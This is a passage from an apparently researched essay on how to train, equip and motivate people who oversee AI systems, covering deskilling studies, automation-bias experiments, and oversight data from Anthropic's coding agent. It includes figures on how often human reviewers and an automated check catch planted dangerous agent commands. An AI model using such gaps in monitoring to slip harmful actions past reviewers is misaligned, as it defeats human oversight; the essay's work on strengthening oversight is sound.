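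Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. It may have helped a good deal, but the result shows that a certificate from a 20-hour course doesn't prove that an overseer can catch a language model's errors. Most workplace AI courses are probably shorter.

General warnings about AI may also miss part of the problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. People seem to have trouble resisting plausible advice whatever its source. That suggests training overseers on the particular errors they will face and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. Gaube and colleagues recommend training that directs attention to relevant signs and feedback on past outcomes, though Qazi's trial tested neither.

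### Whether overseers lose their skills

An overseer who passes a test on the first day may not pass it a year later. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through relying on a machine to exercise it, and the main evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

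Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

However, much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths, and doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three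 months. Two of the four centres started with much higher detection rates than the others, and their rates then fell furthest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good quarter.

Deskilling alone does not easily explain another result in the paper. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than their unaided rate before the system was introduced. Randomised trials usually find that such systems raise detection considerably. Two explanations fit the data. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, the trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because doctors in the unaided groups had become worse at detection through using it.

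A larger study has since looked for lasting harm and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The difference between their rates before and after AI use was not significant once the researchers had adjusted for the mix of patients.

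This weakens the case for deskilling but does not rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the study's margin of error is still consistent with a true fall to roughly 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also explain that the Norwegian doctors had given up the AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect could therefore be real but temporary, more like a change of habit than a loss of ability. Even a temporary effect would matter for oversight, because an overseer normally works with the system every day and has to cope when it suddenly fails, which is closer to the Polish situation.

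A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years, although the doctors may simply have improved with time. The team's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) notes that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and method to support a firm conclusion. Budzyń and colleagues called their own study "hypothesis-generating" when they answered letters about it.

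There is somewhat better evidence that people who rely on AI while learning a skill acquire less of it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted engineers did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill that overseers of AI-written code need. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone, and their assisted scores overstated how well they would do alone. A trainee's good results with the system are therefore weak evidence that the trainee could oversee it.

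### Practice without the system

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, argue that losing some skills to a machine is harmless as long as the institution keeps the ones it needs when the machine is absent or wrong. They propose regular "AI-off" practice, on real work or in simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without AI.

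The list of errors shows which skills those are. In the head-scan example, radiologists need to keep reading scans unaided to notice missed bleeds and to cope with outages. They also need to rehearse the fallback procedure and any intervention they rarely use. Overseers can let a skill fade if no error on the list calls for it.

No study establishes how often overseers should practise. An employer could reasonably test them before the system arrives and again after three months, since the Polish decline, if real, appeared that quickly. The employer could then test people less often if their scores stay steady and give more practice to those whose scores fall. People who have never done the work unaided should pass the test before they start using the system.

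Routine work is a poor test of skill because chance can hide the differences that matter. A doctor whose true adenoma detection rate is 28% could easily record a rate between about 20% and 37% over 100 colonoscopies, so a 6-point decline would be almost undetectable. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) points out that people may also get the most help on harder cases, so weaker results later may only reflect the difficulty of the work. It proposes measuring retained skill on comparable cases done without AI. For an individual overseer, a set of recorded cases with known answers would work best.

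Switching the system off for real patients deprives them of its benefits. In one randomised trial in Sánchez's review, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not. Overseers can instead record their own judgement before they see the system's output. This takes extra time, but it gives them practice on real cases and the employer a record of their unaided performance, while patients still benefit from the AI. It is harder to arrange where the system acts continuously, as in driving or polyp detection, so those overseers will need simulators or scheduled sessions without the system.

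### Three jobs with explicit rules

Some overseers already work under rules much more specific than "necessary competence". Germany's ordinance on driverless vehicles, which took effect in 2022, sets qualifications for the "technical supervisor", who can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or switch the vehicle off remotely. As issued, the ordinance required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a relevant subject such as automotive or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, and a driving licence for the type of vehicle.

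These requirements match the three kinds of knowledge fairly well. The licence covers the road, and the manufacturer's training covers the particular vehicle and its controls. The degree is harder to justify. It may help a supervisor interpret a fault message, but deciding whether a stuck car can safely cross a solid line mostly takes road sense and a good view of the scene. An employer who based the requirements on a list of errors might well accept an experienced bus driver who had passed a test on how the vehicle fails. Strict entry rules also shrink the pool of candidates, which matters if each supervisor then has to cover more vehicles.

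Test drivers sit in the vehicle and take the wheel when an experimental driving system makes a mistake. In 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice for selecting, training and supervising these drivers. Companies typically check applicants' driving records and train them in stages, from the classroom to a closed track to public roads. On the track, instructors can trigger faults so that drivers learn what a failure looks like and how fast they must react. Drivers can then practise intervening when they notice a fault, which they cannot do in a lecture on AI literacy.

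Nuclear reactor operators face the most extensive licensing requirements. Under US federal rules, an operator must pass a written examination and an operating test, and regulators draw the content partly from a systematic analysis of the operator's duties. The licence is for a particular plant and lasts six years. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter. If the licence becomes inactive, the operator must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming the role. Operators also retrain continuously, with an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

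Several of these features would suit AI overseers. An employer can base the test on an analysis of the job, tie the qualification to a particular system, have overseers rehearse rare failures and require recent practice. The quarterly minimum needs adapting, because reactor operators practise their skill on shift, whereas working with an AI system may erode an overseer's skill. The overseer's minimum should therefore count cases handled without the AI.

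The six-year licences used for reactor operators would not suit overseers of AI systems. Reactors change slowly, and engineers have spent decades cataloguing how they fail. A provider can replace an AI model several times a year, and the new version may make fewer errors but include kinds that overseers have never seen. An overseer's qualification should lapse when the system changes significantly, at least until the overseer passes a short test on the new version's errors. Full licensing would also be too expensive for many uses. It makes sense for a few thousand reactor operators, but a firm that screens job applicants could start by giving its overseers a half-day test on prepared cases.

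AI-free tests seem able to distinguish people who have a skill from people who rely on AI for it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in how they practised, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. The results are consistent with AI-free qualifying tests admitting people who used AI to supplement their practice and excluding those who used it as a substitute. Yao could not tell directly from the data who used AI, but an employer reading a candidate's portfolio faces the same difficulty.

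### When the system is better than the overseer

All of this assumes that a qualified person can tell when the system is wrong, which is doubtful for a growing number of tasks. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) notes that human experts score about 65% on a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions, while the leading model in 2026 scores around 94%.

Doctors were in this position even with a much older model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score on difficult written cases was 74% without the model and 76% with it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet access to it barely improved the doctors' scores.

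An overseer with a veto can even make matters worse. Treat these scores, very loosely, as chances of being right, and suppose that the overseer's errors are unrelated to the system's. In a given case, the chances that exactly one of them is right are:

System right, overseer wrong: 0.92 × 0.26 = 0.24

System wrong, overseer right: 0.08 × 0.74 = 0.06

When either the system or the overseer is right and the other is wrong, the system is right four times out of five. An overseer who overrode it at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 92% to 74%. Before overriding a more accurate system, the overseer therefore needs evidence beyond the disagreement itself that the particular output is wrong.

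Fortunately, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. A radiologist can look at the spot that the system has marked. Checking a diagnosis expressed in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making it. (Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it.)

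Less capable overseers can still catch several sorts of error:

- *Missing facts.* The overseer may know something that the system does not, because it is visible at the bedside or came up in an interview. Hart's catheter may have been such a fact.
- *Broken rules.* A recommended dose above the legal maximum or a contract without a required clause is wrong however clever the reasoning behind it. Software can run many of these checks and show the overseer only the failures.
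- *False support.* Someone who could not have written a legal argument can still look up whether the cited judgment exists and contains the quoted passage.
- *Unfamiliar conditions.* A clerk can notice that a system tested on adults is assessing a child, provided that somebody has written down what the system was tested on.
- *Odd patterns.* An analyst with no medical training can see that a tool has flagged twice as many patients since Tuesday.

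The last two depend heavily on tools. Gaube and colleagues list signals that can alert an overseer to a problem, including unusual distributions of outputs, reliable confidence estimates, conflicts with outside benchmarks, and mismatches between a system's training data and the setting where it is now used. An overseer who receives only the final answer has none of these signals. Explanations generated after the fact are less useful than they look. Sánchez notes that different explanation methods can contradict each other about the same prediction, and that a persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping anyone tell right outputs from wrong ones.

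The World Economic Forum essay proposes qualifying overseers by asking whether they could still do the job without the AI. That is the right question for someone who has to take over during an outage, but for catching errors it can be both too strict and too lenient. A clerk who could never make the diagnosis may reliably spot that the system has mixed up two patients, and a doctor who diagnoses well unaided may miss most of the 8% of cases that a more capable system gets wrong. It would be better to test each overseer on the specific errors they are assigned to catch, with the tools they will have at work.

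Some errors will remain that nobody can assign to an overseer. For example, a system may misjudge a subtle trade-off between two treatments while breaking no rules and citing only sources that check out. If the better doctors also disagree about the choice, an overseer's approval adds very little. The employer can track patients' outcomes and compare them with results elsewhere, which may reveal the error after several hundred cases. Until then, the employer should not count the overseer as a safeguard against that error when deciding whether the system is safe enough to use.

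## Keeping overseers attentive and willing to intervene

An expert overseer can still let a wrong output through by not looking or by not acting on what they saw. The job itself causes much of this. Wrong outputs are rare, so most checks find nothing. The work is dull, employers often reward speed, and overseers can easily feel that the machine shares the responsibility. Employers tend to respond with training or new procedures, but Alberdi et al. (2009), who reviewed research on alerting systems, warn that these do not address every cause of apparent over-reliance.

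### Why capable people stop looking

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how much an automated aid can reduce watchfulness. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events, each of which required a button press. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

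Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although their instruments contradicted every one.

Blind trust in the aid does not explain this, because the students relied on it even though they underestimated it. They guessed on average that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They also did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 events against 83.7 without it, so an employer who looked only at the total would have seen an improvement.

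In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, twelve computer scientists and psychologists, all with grading experience, had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything by hand, and later judged this inefficient and impossible to finish. Although they knew the subject, participants reported feeling bored, tired and useless. Some talked of checking whatever was easiest or most fun. An overseer who starts with the easy answers may stay busy the whole time without reaching the ones the AI got wrong.

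A quota can have the same effect without anyone telling the overseer to skip checks. Suppose a proper check takes three minutes and the overseer has six working hours after breaks and meetings. That is enough time for 120 cases, but if the employer expects 400, the overseer has only 54 seconds for each.

One grader felt safer because the AI shared responsibility for the marks, while another insisted that a person, not the AI, had to be responsible for a grade. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that people working with a far superior system may be right to feel that they contribute little. Managers and other outsiders may overrate that contribution and blame the person for an accident even when trusting the system was reasonable. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes the result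 as a reviewer who is formally responsible but relies too heavily on the machine.

### Fitting intentions at work

Fitting intentions, the last of the four conditions of effective oversight, are hard to observe, but an employer can ask who gains if a wrong output goes uncorrected. A recruiter paid per vacancy filled gains from approving the shortlist, and a claims reviewer whose bonus depends on low payouts gains whenever a wrongful refusal goes through. Such conflicts usually show up in the pay scheme or the reporting line, so the employer can remove them without judging anyone's character.

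Indifference is harder to address. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a paper on the ethics of relying on machines, distinguishes people who follow a system without checking easily available contrary evidence from people who know of that evidence and follow the system anyway. It likens the first case to complacency and associates it with negligence. This distinction helps identify what an overseer needs. One who never opens the file needs more time, or a reason to open it. A course on reading files would not help an overseer who reads the file, sees that it contradicts the output and approves anyway. That overseer may believe that the machine knows better, fear the consequences of objecting, or not care about the applicant.

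Overseeing an AI system can itself make people indifferent. Participants at the seminar reported by Langer and colleagues invented a border agent called Otto, who once found deep meaning in his decisions and burns out when AI reduces his role to a formality. Otto is fictional, but the graders did feel useless after 20 minutes.

Caring about people can also skew oversight. One grader who looked for undeserved points felt bad about taking marks away from students. Another tried to save students from failing because of an AI error and felt better about the work, reasoning that too many points do not hurt a student. But undeserved points can hurt others who are competing with that student for a scholarship. Overseers may readily sympathise with the person whose case they are reviewing and forget everyone else, so their instructions should name both kinds of error and the people each one harms.

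### Making overseers answer for their decisions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a simulated flight task to test whether people rely on an aid less blindly when they have to answer for their work. Some participants were accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for narrower things such as speed or steering. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions than those accountable for nothing. Accountability for speed or steering did not bring the same benefit, which suggests that judging reviewers mainly by cases closed per hour may not make them more attentive.

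Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights with similar traps. They found that imposing accountability made no significant difference, perhaps because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did double-check more and make fewer errors. But this finding came from a post hoc analysis, and the feeling may not have caused the checking, since a conscientious pilot may be inclined to both.

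A later experiment was more encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the worse aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) studied 40 people working alongside an AI on more equal terms. Accountable participants shared more, which is evidence about cooperation rather than catching mistakes. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins notes that much of the older research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, and questions whether it applies to people dealing with machines.

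Holding novices accountable for accuracy therefore seems to help them in short laboratory sessions, but it is not known whether doing so keeps professionals alert after months on the job.

### Better systems and lazier people

Not checking an AI system can be sensible when the system is good. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models someone who can either follow the AI or check, which guarantees the right answer but reduces the decision's value to them. If a right decision is worth 1 and checking subtracts 0.10, a checked decision is worth 0.90.

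AI 85% likely to be right: following it is worth 0.85, so they check, and the decision is always right.

AI 92% likely to be right: following it is worth 0.92, so they don't check, and the decision is right 92% of the time.

The better AI has made the decisions worse. If the person cared twice as much about being right, checking would cost only a twentieth of what was at stake and they would check in both cases. (The model assumes that checking always gives the right answer. Dell'Acqua admits that this is unrealistic, but expects the tension to remain without it.)

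Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each for a software job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew who deserved an interview. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always, and he told them how accurate their AI was. Everyone earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. The results cover only the last 32 applications, which followed a practice period with feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

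| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

The 75% and 85% groups clearly differed in time spent. They did not differ significantly in how often recruiters clicked to uncover more of an application, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort. They also did not differ significantly in the share of correct decisions, and the gap of one percentage point could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Only the measure that also counts recruiters' confidence favours the weaker AI, and that difference falls just short of significance at the 5% level (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

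In this study, recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent longer. People often cite the experiment as proof that good AI makes workers careless, but it is better evidence that an openly mediocre system makes them look harder.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some", so the wording may have affected recruiters more than the percentages did. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result on time. He also points out that recruiters would have scored 85% by always following the 85% AI, but they overruled it often enough to lose almost 11 points.

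An employer should not install a worse AI system to keep overseers attentive. The 75%-accurate AI was ten percentage points less accurate than the better one, and recruiters who used it did about as well as it would have done alone. Describing a good system's mistakes more bluntly would not reduce its accuracy, and Collins suggests testing whether this is enough to keep people attentive.

Recruiters with more hiring experience gained about 3 points from the 75% AI, while the others gained less than half a point. But the experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI (11 points against 17). Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced people are more willing to rely on their own judgment. This helps only when the AI makes mistakes they can correct.

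### What approval rates can hide

Coding agents provide data on oversight by real users. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and attributes their loss of close attention to "approval fatigue". By August 2026, the acceptance rate had risen to the 97% mentioned earlier. Users may have become more careless, the agent may have been proposing fewer bad commands, or the mix of requests may have changed.

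A user's approval rate alone doesn't show whether they are rejecting dangerous requests. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and each rejects 30, for an approval rate of 97%. One rejects all 10 dangerous requests and 20 that they merely dislike. The other rejects 30 that they dislike and approves all 10 dangerous ones.

This is why the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment are better evidence than any approval rate. Testers rejected 13.6% of them, while the company's automated check blocked 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only 6 that the check had allowed.

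According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Fatigue is probably one reason, but users may also have reasonably judged that most commands are harmless.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reports that new users use full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent's work as a whole.

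That may be right, but the interruptions do not show that experienced users are more watchful. Users who approve every command can refuse a bad one when asked, but once they turn approval off they can only interrupt, so the change of settings alone would lead to more interruptions. Anthropic also acknowledges that approving each action is the default, so some of the shift may just reflect users' preferred settings. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists other causes of the agent's growing independence, including more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

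One way to deal with rare errors is to filter the cases before a person sees them. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check flagged 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones, although the latter figure comes from only 52 examples. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a person reviews only what the check flags:

Harmless actions flagged: 0.004 × 9,990 ≈ 40

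Harmful actions flagged: 0.83 × 10 ≈ 8

The person now reviews 48 actions, and about one in six is harmful instead of one in a thousand, so their checks often find something. But nobody sees the other two harmful actions, so the employer needs some other protection against them. Anthropic itself still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### Designing the job

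Employers can also change the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* derives twelve points for designers to consider from its workshops and from SMART, a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives a sense of mastery, allows autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands. The workshop participants only drew interfaces on paper, and nobody measured whether the designs helped anyone catch more errors. The table separates ideas based on this kind of reasoning from those that someone has tested.

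| Choice | What an employer could do | Evidence on catching errors |
|---|---|---|
| Task variety | Mix different kinds of case, and combine oversight with other work | Inferred from work-design theory and the graders' boredom |
| Autonomy | Let overseers choose the order and method of review, within stated limits | Inferred; some graders would have used the freedom to pick easy answers |
| Feedback | Show what each intervention changed and how cases turned out | Inferred; Dell'Acqua gave all his recruiters early feedback, so his results cannot isolate its effect |
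| Shift length | Keep sessions short and schedule breaks | Indirect; Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in a session |
| Case load | Set the quota by how long a full check takes | Inferred from the time available per case |

Autonomy needs the most care. The graders had plenty of freedom over how to work, but this did not make the work feel meaningful, and they were unsure whether their job was to grade or to oversee. Two groups therefore removed the buttons for accepting or rejecting individual answers from their designs, so that nobody would feel obliged to regrade every paper. This suits exam marking, where an overseer can look for patterns and ask the AI to mark a whole question again, but it would not suit face matching under the AI Act, where two people have to confirm each result.

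To give overseers feedback and make their work more meaningful, several groups wanted the interface to put borderline cases first, such as students just below the pass mark or the answers about which the AI was least confident. These are good cases to start with, but an employer should also include some where the AI is confident, because otherwise nobody will see its confident mistakes. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with colleagues. The name is unkind to students, but a shared collection of odd cases could also alert other overseers to a new kind of failure. Another group presented its AI as a dancing penguin. According to the paper, a likeable machine may satisfy people's wish for company but also make them rely on it too much.

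The study has little on shift length beyond participants' suggestion of reminders to take a break. Anthropic's experiment is more informative, because testers rejected far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more requests. But nobody assigned testers to long or short sessions, so those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. For rapid approvals, an employer could start with blocks of well under 50 decisions and see whether its overseers catch more problems. Complex cases will need a different limit.

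The problem of case load has a more definite solution. If a proper check takes three minutes, the employer in the earlier example has to accept 120 reviews a day, hire more people, or choose which 120 of the 400 cases to review. If the employer keeps the quota at 400, the overseer has to choose which cases to check properly, and will probably do so without telling anyone.

### Pay, justification, feedback and rotation

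The usual ways to raise effort won't help much when an overseer has 54 seconds per case, so an employer should reduce the workload before trying them.

Pay is the most direct. In Dell'Acqua's model a bonus for being right makes checking worthwhile, and he suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive. His experiment did not test this, since every recruiter could earn the bonus. The danger is in what the employer pays for. A bonus for every override rewards needless ones, and a bonus for speed or for agreeing with the system rewards none at all. Suppose instead that the overseer gains R for a correct override and loses L for a needless one. If they think the output has a probability p of being wrong, overriding pays when:

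p × R > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (R + L)

If the penalty for a needless override, L, is zero, overseers gain by overriding whenever they have any doubt. If a correct override earns $4 and a needless one costs $1, overriding pays once the chance of error exceeds 20%. That is the right threshold if accepting a wrong output does four times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, so the employer can set the amounts by comparing the two harms. The scheme works only where somebody eventually finds out whether the output was wrong. In hiring, nobody learns how a rejected candidate would have performed, so the scheme can cover only test cases with known answers, and overseers may make an effort only on cases they recognise as tests.

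Requiring overseers to justify their decisions is cheaper, and the accountability experiments give it some support. It backfires when only overrides must be justified, because overseers can then avoid writing a report by approving the output. The employer could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of both overrides and approvals. Even then, overseers may become too critical. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who are more accountable examine advice more critically, which draws their attention to an algorithm's known imperfections and can offset the trust they would otherwise place in it for its high accuracy. An overseer who expects questions may therefore reject a good output because their own judgement is easier to defend than the machine's.

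Telling overseers how their cases turned out could help them judge when to step in. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* recommends showing both users and their managers how much the person contributes to the results, which might also reduce unfair blame. But if the system is right 99 times in 100, feedback will almost always show that checking was unnecessary. Seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among real cases, give overseers something to find and make it possible to show them what they missed. Too many would make the system look worse than it is and encourage needless overrides. Skitka's students underestimated their aid and still did not check it enough, so lowering people's opinion of a system is an unreliable way to keep them attentive.

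Rotation limits how long anyone spends on the dullest part of the job. It also fits well with the practice discussed in the previous section if overseers spend the rest of the day doing the same kind of work without AI. Its weakness is that overseers may not know what happened before they took over. A remote operator who takes over a fleet of cars at two o'clock may not know that one has been braking oddly since noon, and someone who reviews a hiring tool only on Tuesdays may not notice that its rankings have drifted. Rotation therefore suits self-contained cases, such as individual scans or exam answers, better than continuous monitoring. Where problems build up slowly, the outgoing overseer needs time to brief the next one, and the employer has to count that as working time.

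## What overseers risk when they override or approve

Overseers can get into trouble for overriding a correct output or approving a wrong one. These two risks are seldom equal, and the imbalance affects how much doubt an overseer needs before objecting.

### What overseers stand to lose

A nurse who ignores an alert mostly fears her manager, while a doctor in the same hospital may worry more about a lawsuit. In a survey of breast-imaging specialists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% of respondents named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Hospitals and insurers often pay the damages, but the doctor still has to go through the case. Prosecutors occasionally charge the operator after a death, and a judge who faces election can lose because one person they released committed a crime.

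Content moderators can suffer from the material itself, because they spend their shifts looking at violence and abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health.

| Risk | After a needless override | After approving a wrong output | Who bears it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | More likely, since the overseer departed from procedure | Less likely if procedure was to follow the output | Nurses, moderators and other employees |
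| Lawsuit | Possible if someone is hurt | Possible if someone is hurt | Doctors, with their hospitals and insurers |
| Prosecution | Rare | Rare, and mostly after a death | Drivers and others at the controls |
| Loss of reputation | Critics can say the overseer ignored a warning | The overseer can try to blame the system | Judges and other named decision-makers |
| Distress | Depends on the material, not the decision | Depends on the material, not the decision | Content moderators |

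Distressing material makes checking more painful for overseers, whatever they then decide. A moderator who watches a video to the end probably suffers more than one who glances at the first frame and accepts the software's label.

Using an AI system does not usually relieve professionals of liability. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts still hold the doctor responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. Doctors may eventually also be negligent if they ignore an AI tool that has become part of standard care. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

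### How much doubt it takes to override

The bonus formula in the previous section has a counterpart for penalties. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong. Suppose that overriding a correct output costs the overseer *a*, approving a wrong one costs them *b*, and a right decision costs them nothing. Their expected costs are:

Overriding: (1 − p) × a

Approving: p × b

A self-interested overseer overrides only when that is the cheaper option:

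p × b > (1 − p) × a, which means p > a / (a + b)

The same formula gives the best threshold for the public if we replace the harm to the overseer with the harm to everyone affected. If approving a wrong output does ten times as much harm as a needless override, the overseer should step in once the chance of error exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. But if a needless override harms the overseer three times as much as a wrong approval, they will wait until the chance of error exceeds 75%.

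Between 9% and 75%, the overseer has enough doubt to justify an override but is better off keeping quiet. Suppose they review 1,000 outputs, each with a 40% chance of being wrong:

| | Harm to the public | Cost to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all (400 wrong approvals) | 4,000 | 400 |
| Override all (600 needless overrides) | 600 | 1,800 |

By staying silent here, the overseer avoids a loss of 1,400 but leaves the public 3,400 worse off. This need not feel like cowardice, because each of these outputs is more likely right than wrong, and an overseer who approves them can honestly say they thought the system was probably correct.

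An overseer can risk more by overriding needlessly than by approving a wrong output, even when the official penalty for a wrong approval is harsher. Suppose an employer sets a penalty of 10 for a wrong approval and 3 for a needless override. If managers trace only one wrong approval in ten to the overseer but notice every needless override, the expected penalties are 1 and 3. Overrides tend to be easy to trace because the overseer has to act and often has to give a reason. Some hospitals also keep the AI's findings permanently with the patient's images, so a lawyer can discover years later that a radiologist dismissed a correct finding.

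Raising both penalties in proportion would not help. Doubling them, for example, leaves the threshold at 75%. To lower it to 9%, an employer would have to make the overseer's penalty for a wrong approval ten times the penalty for a needless override. The employer could raise the penalty for a wrong approval from 1 to 30, but few people would want the job. Cutting the penalty for a needless override from 3 to 0.1 would lower the threshold by the same amount.

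Some costs come with every override, right or wrong, such as writing a report or arguing with the charge nurse. If these add up to c, the threshold becomes:

p > (a + c) / (a + b)

With the figures above, a burden of 0.5 per override raises the threshold from 75% to 87.5%. With a burden of 1, the overseer never gains by overriding, even when certain that the output is wrong. A long form may therefore discourage overrides more than a threat of discipline does.

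Few overseers calculate their own risk this way, and many accept it because they care about the person affected. Adam Hart refused to give the fluids despite a direct instruction. The rule describes only what self-interest favors, and an overseer who cares about patients may still give in to self-interest when tired or unsure.

### How jurors might judge a doctor

For American doctors, the risks of overriding and of approving an AI's advice both depend partly on what a jury would think. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment that recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed its checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with advice from an AI system. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy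 drug or an unusual dose five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient always came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

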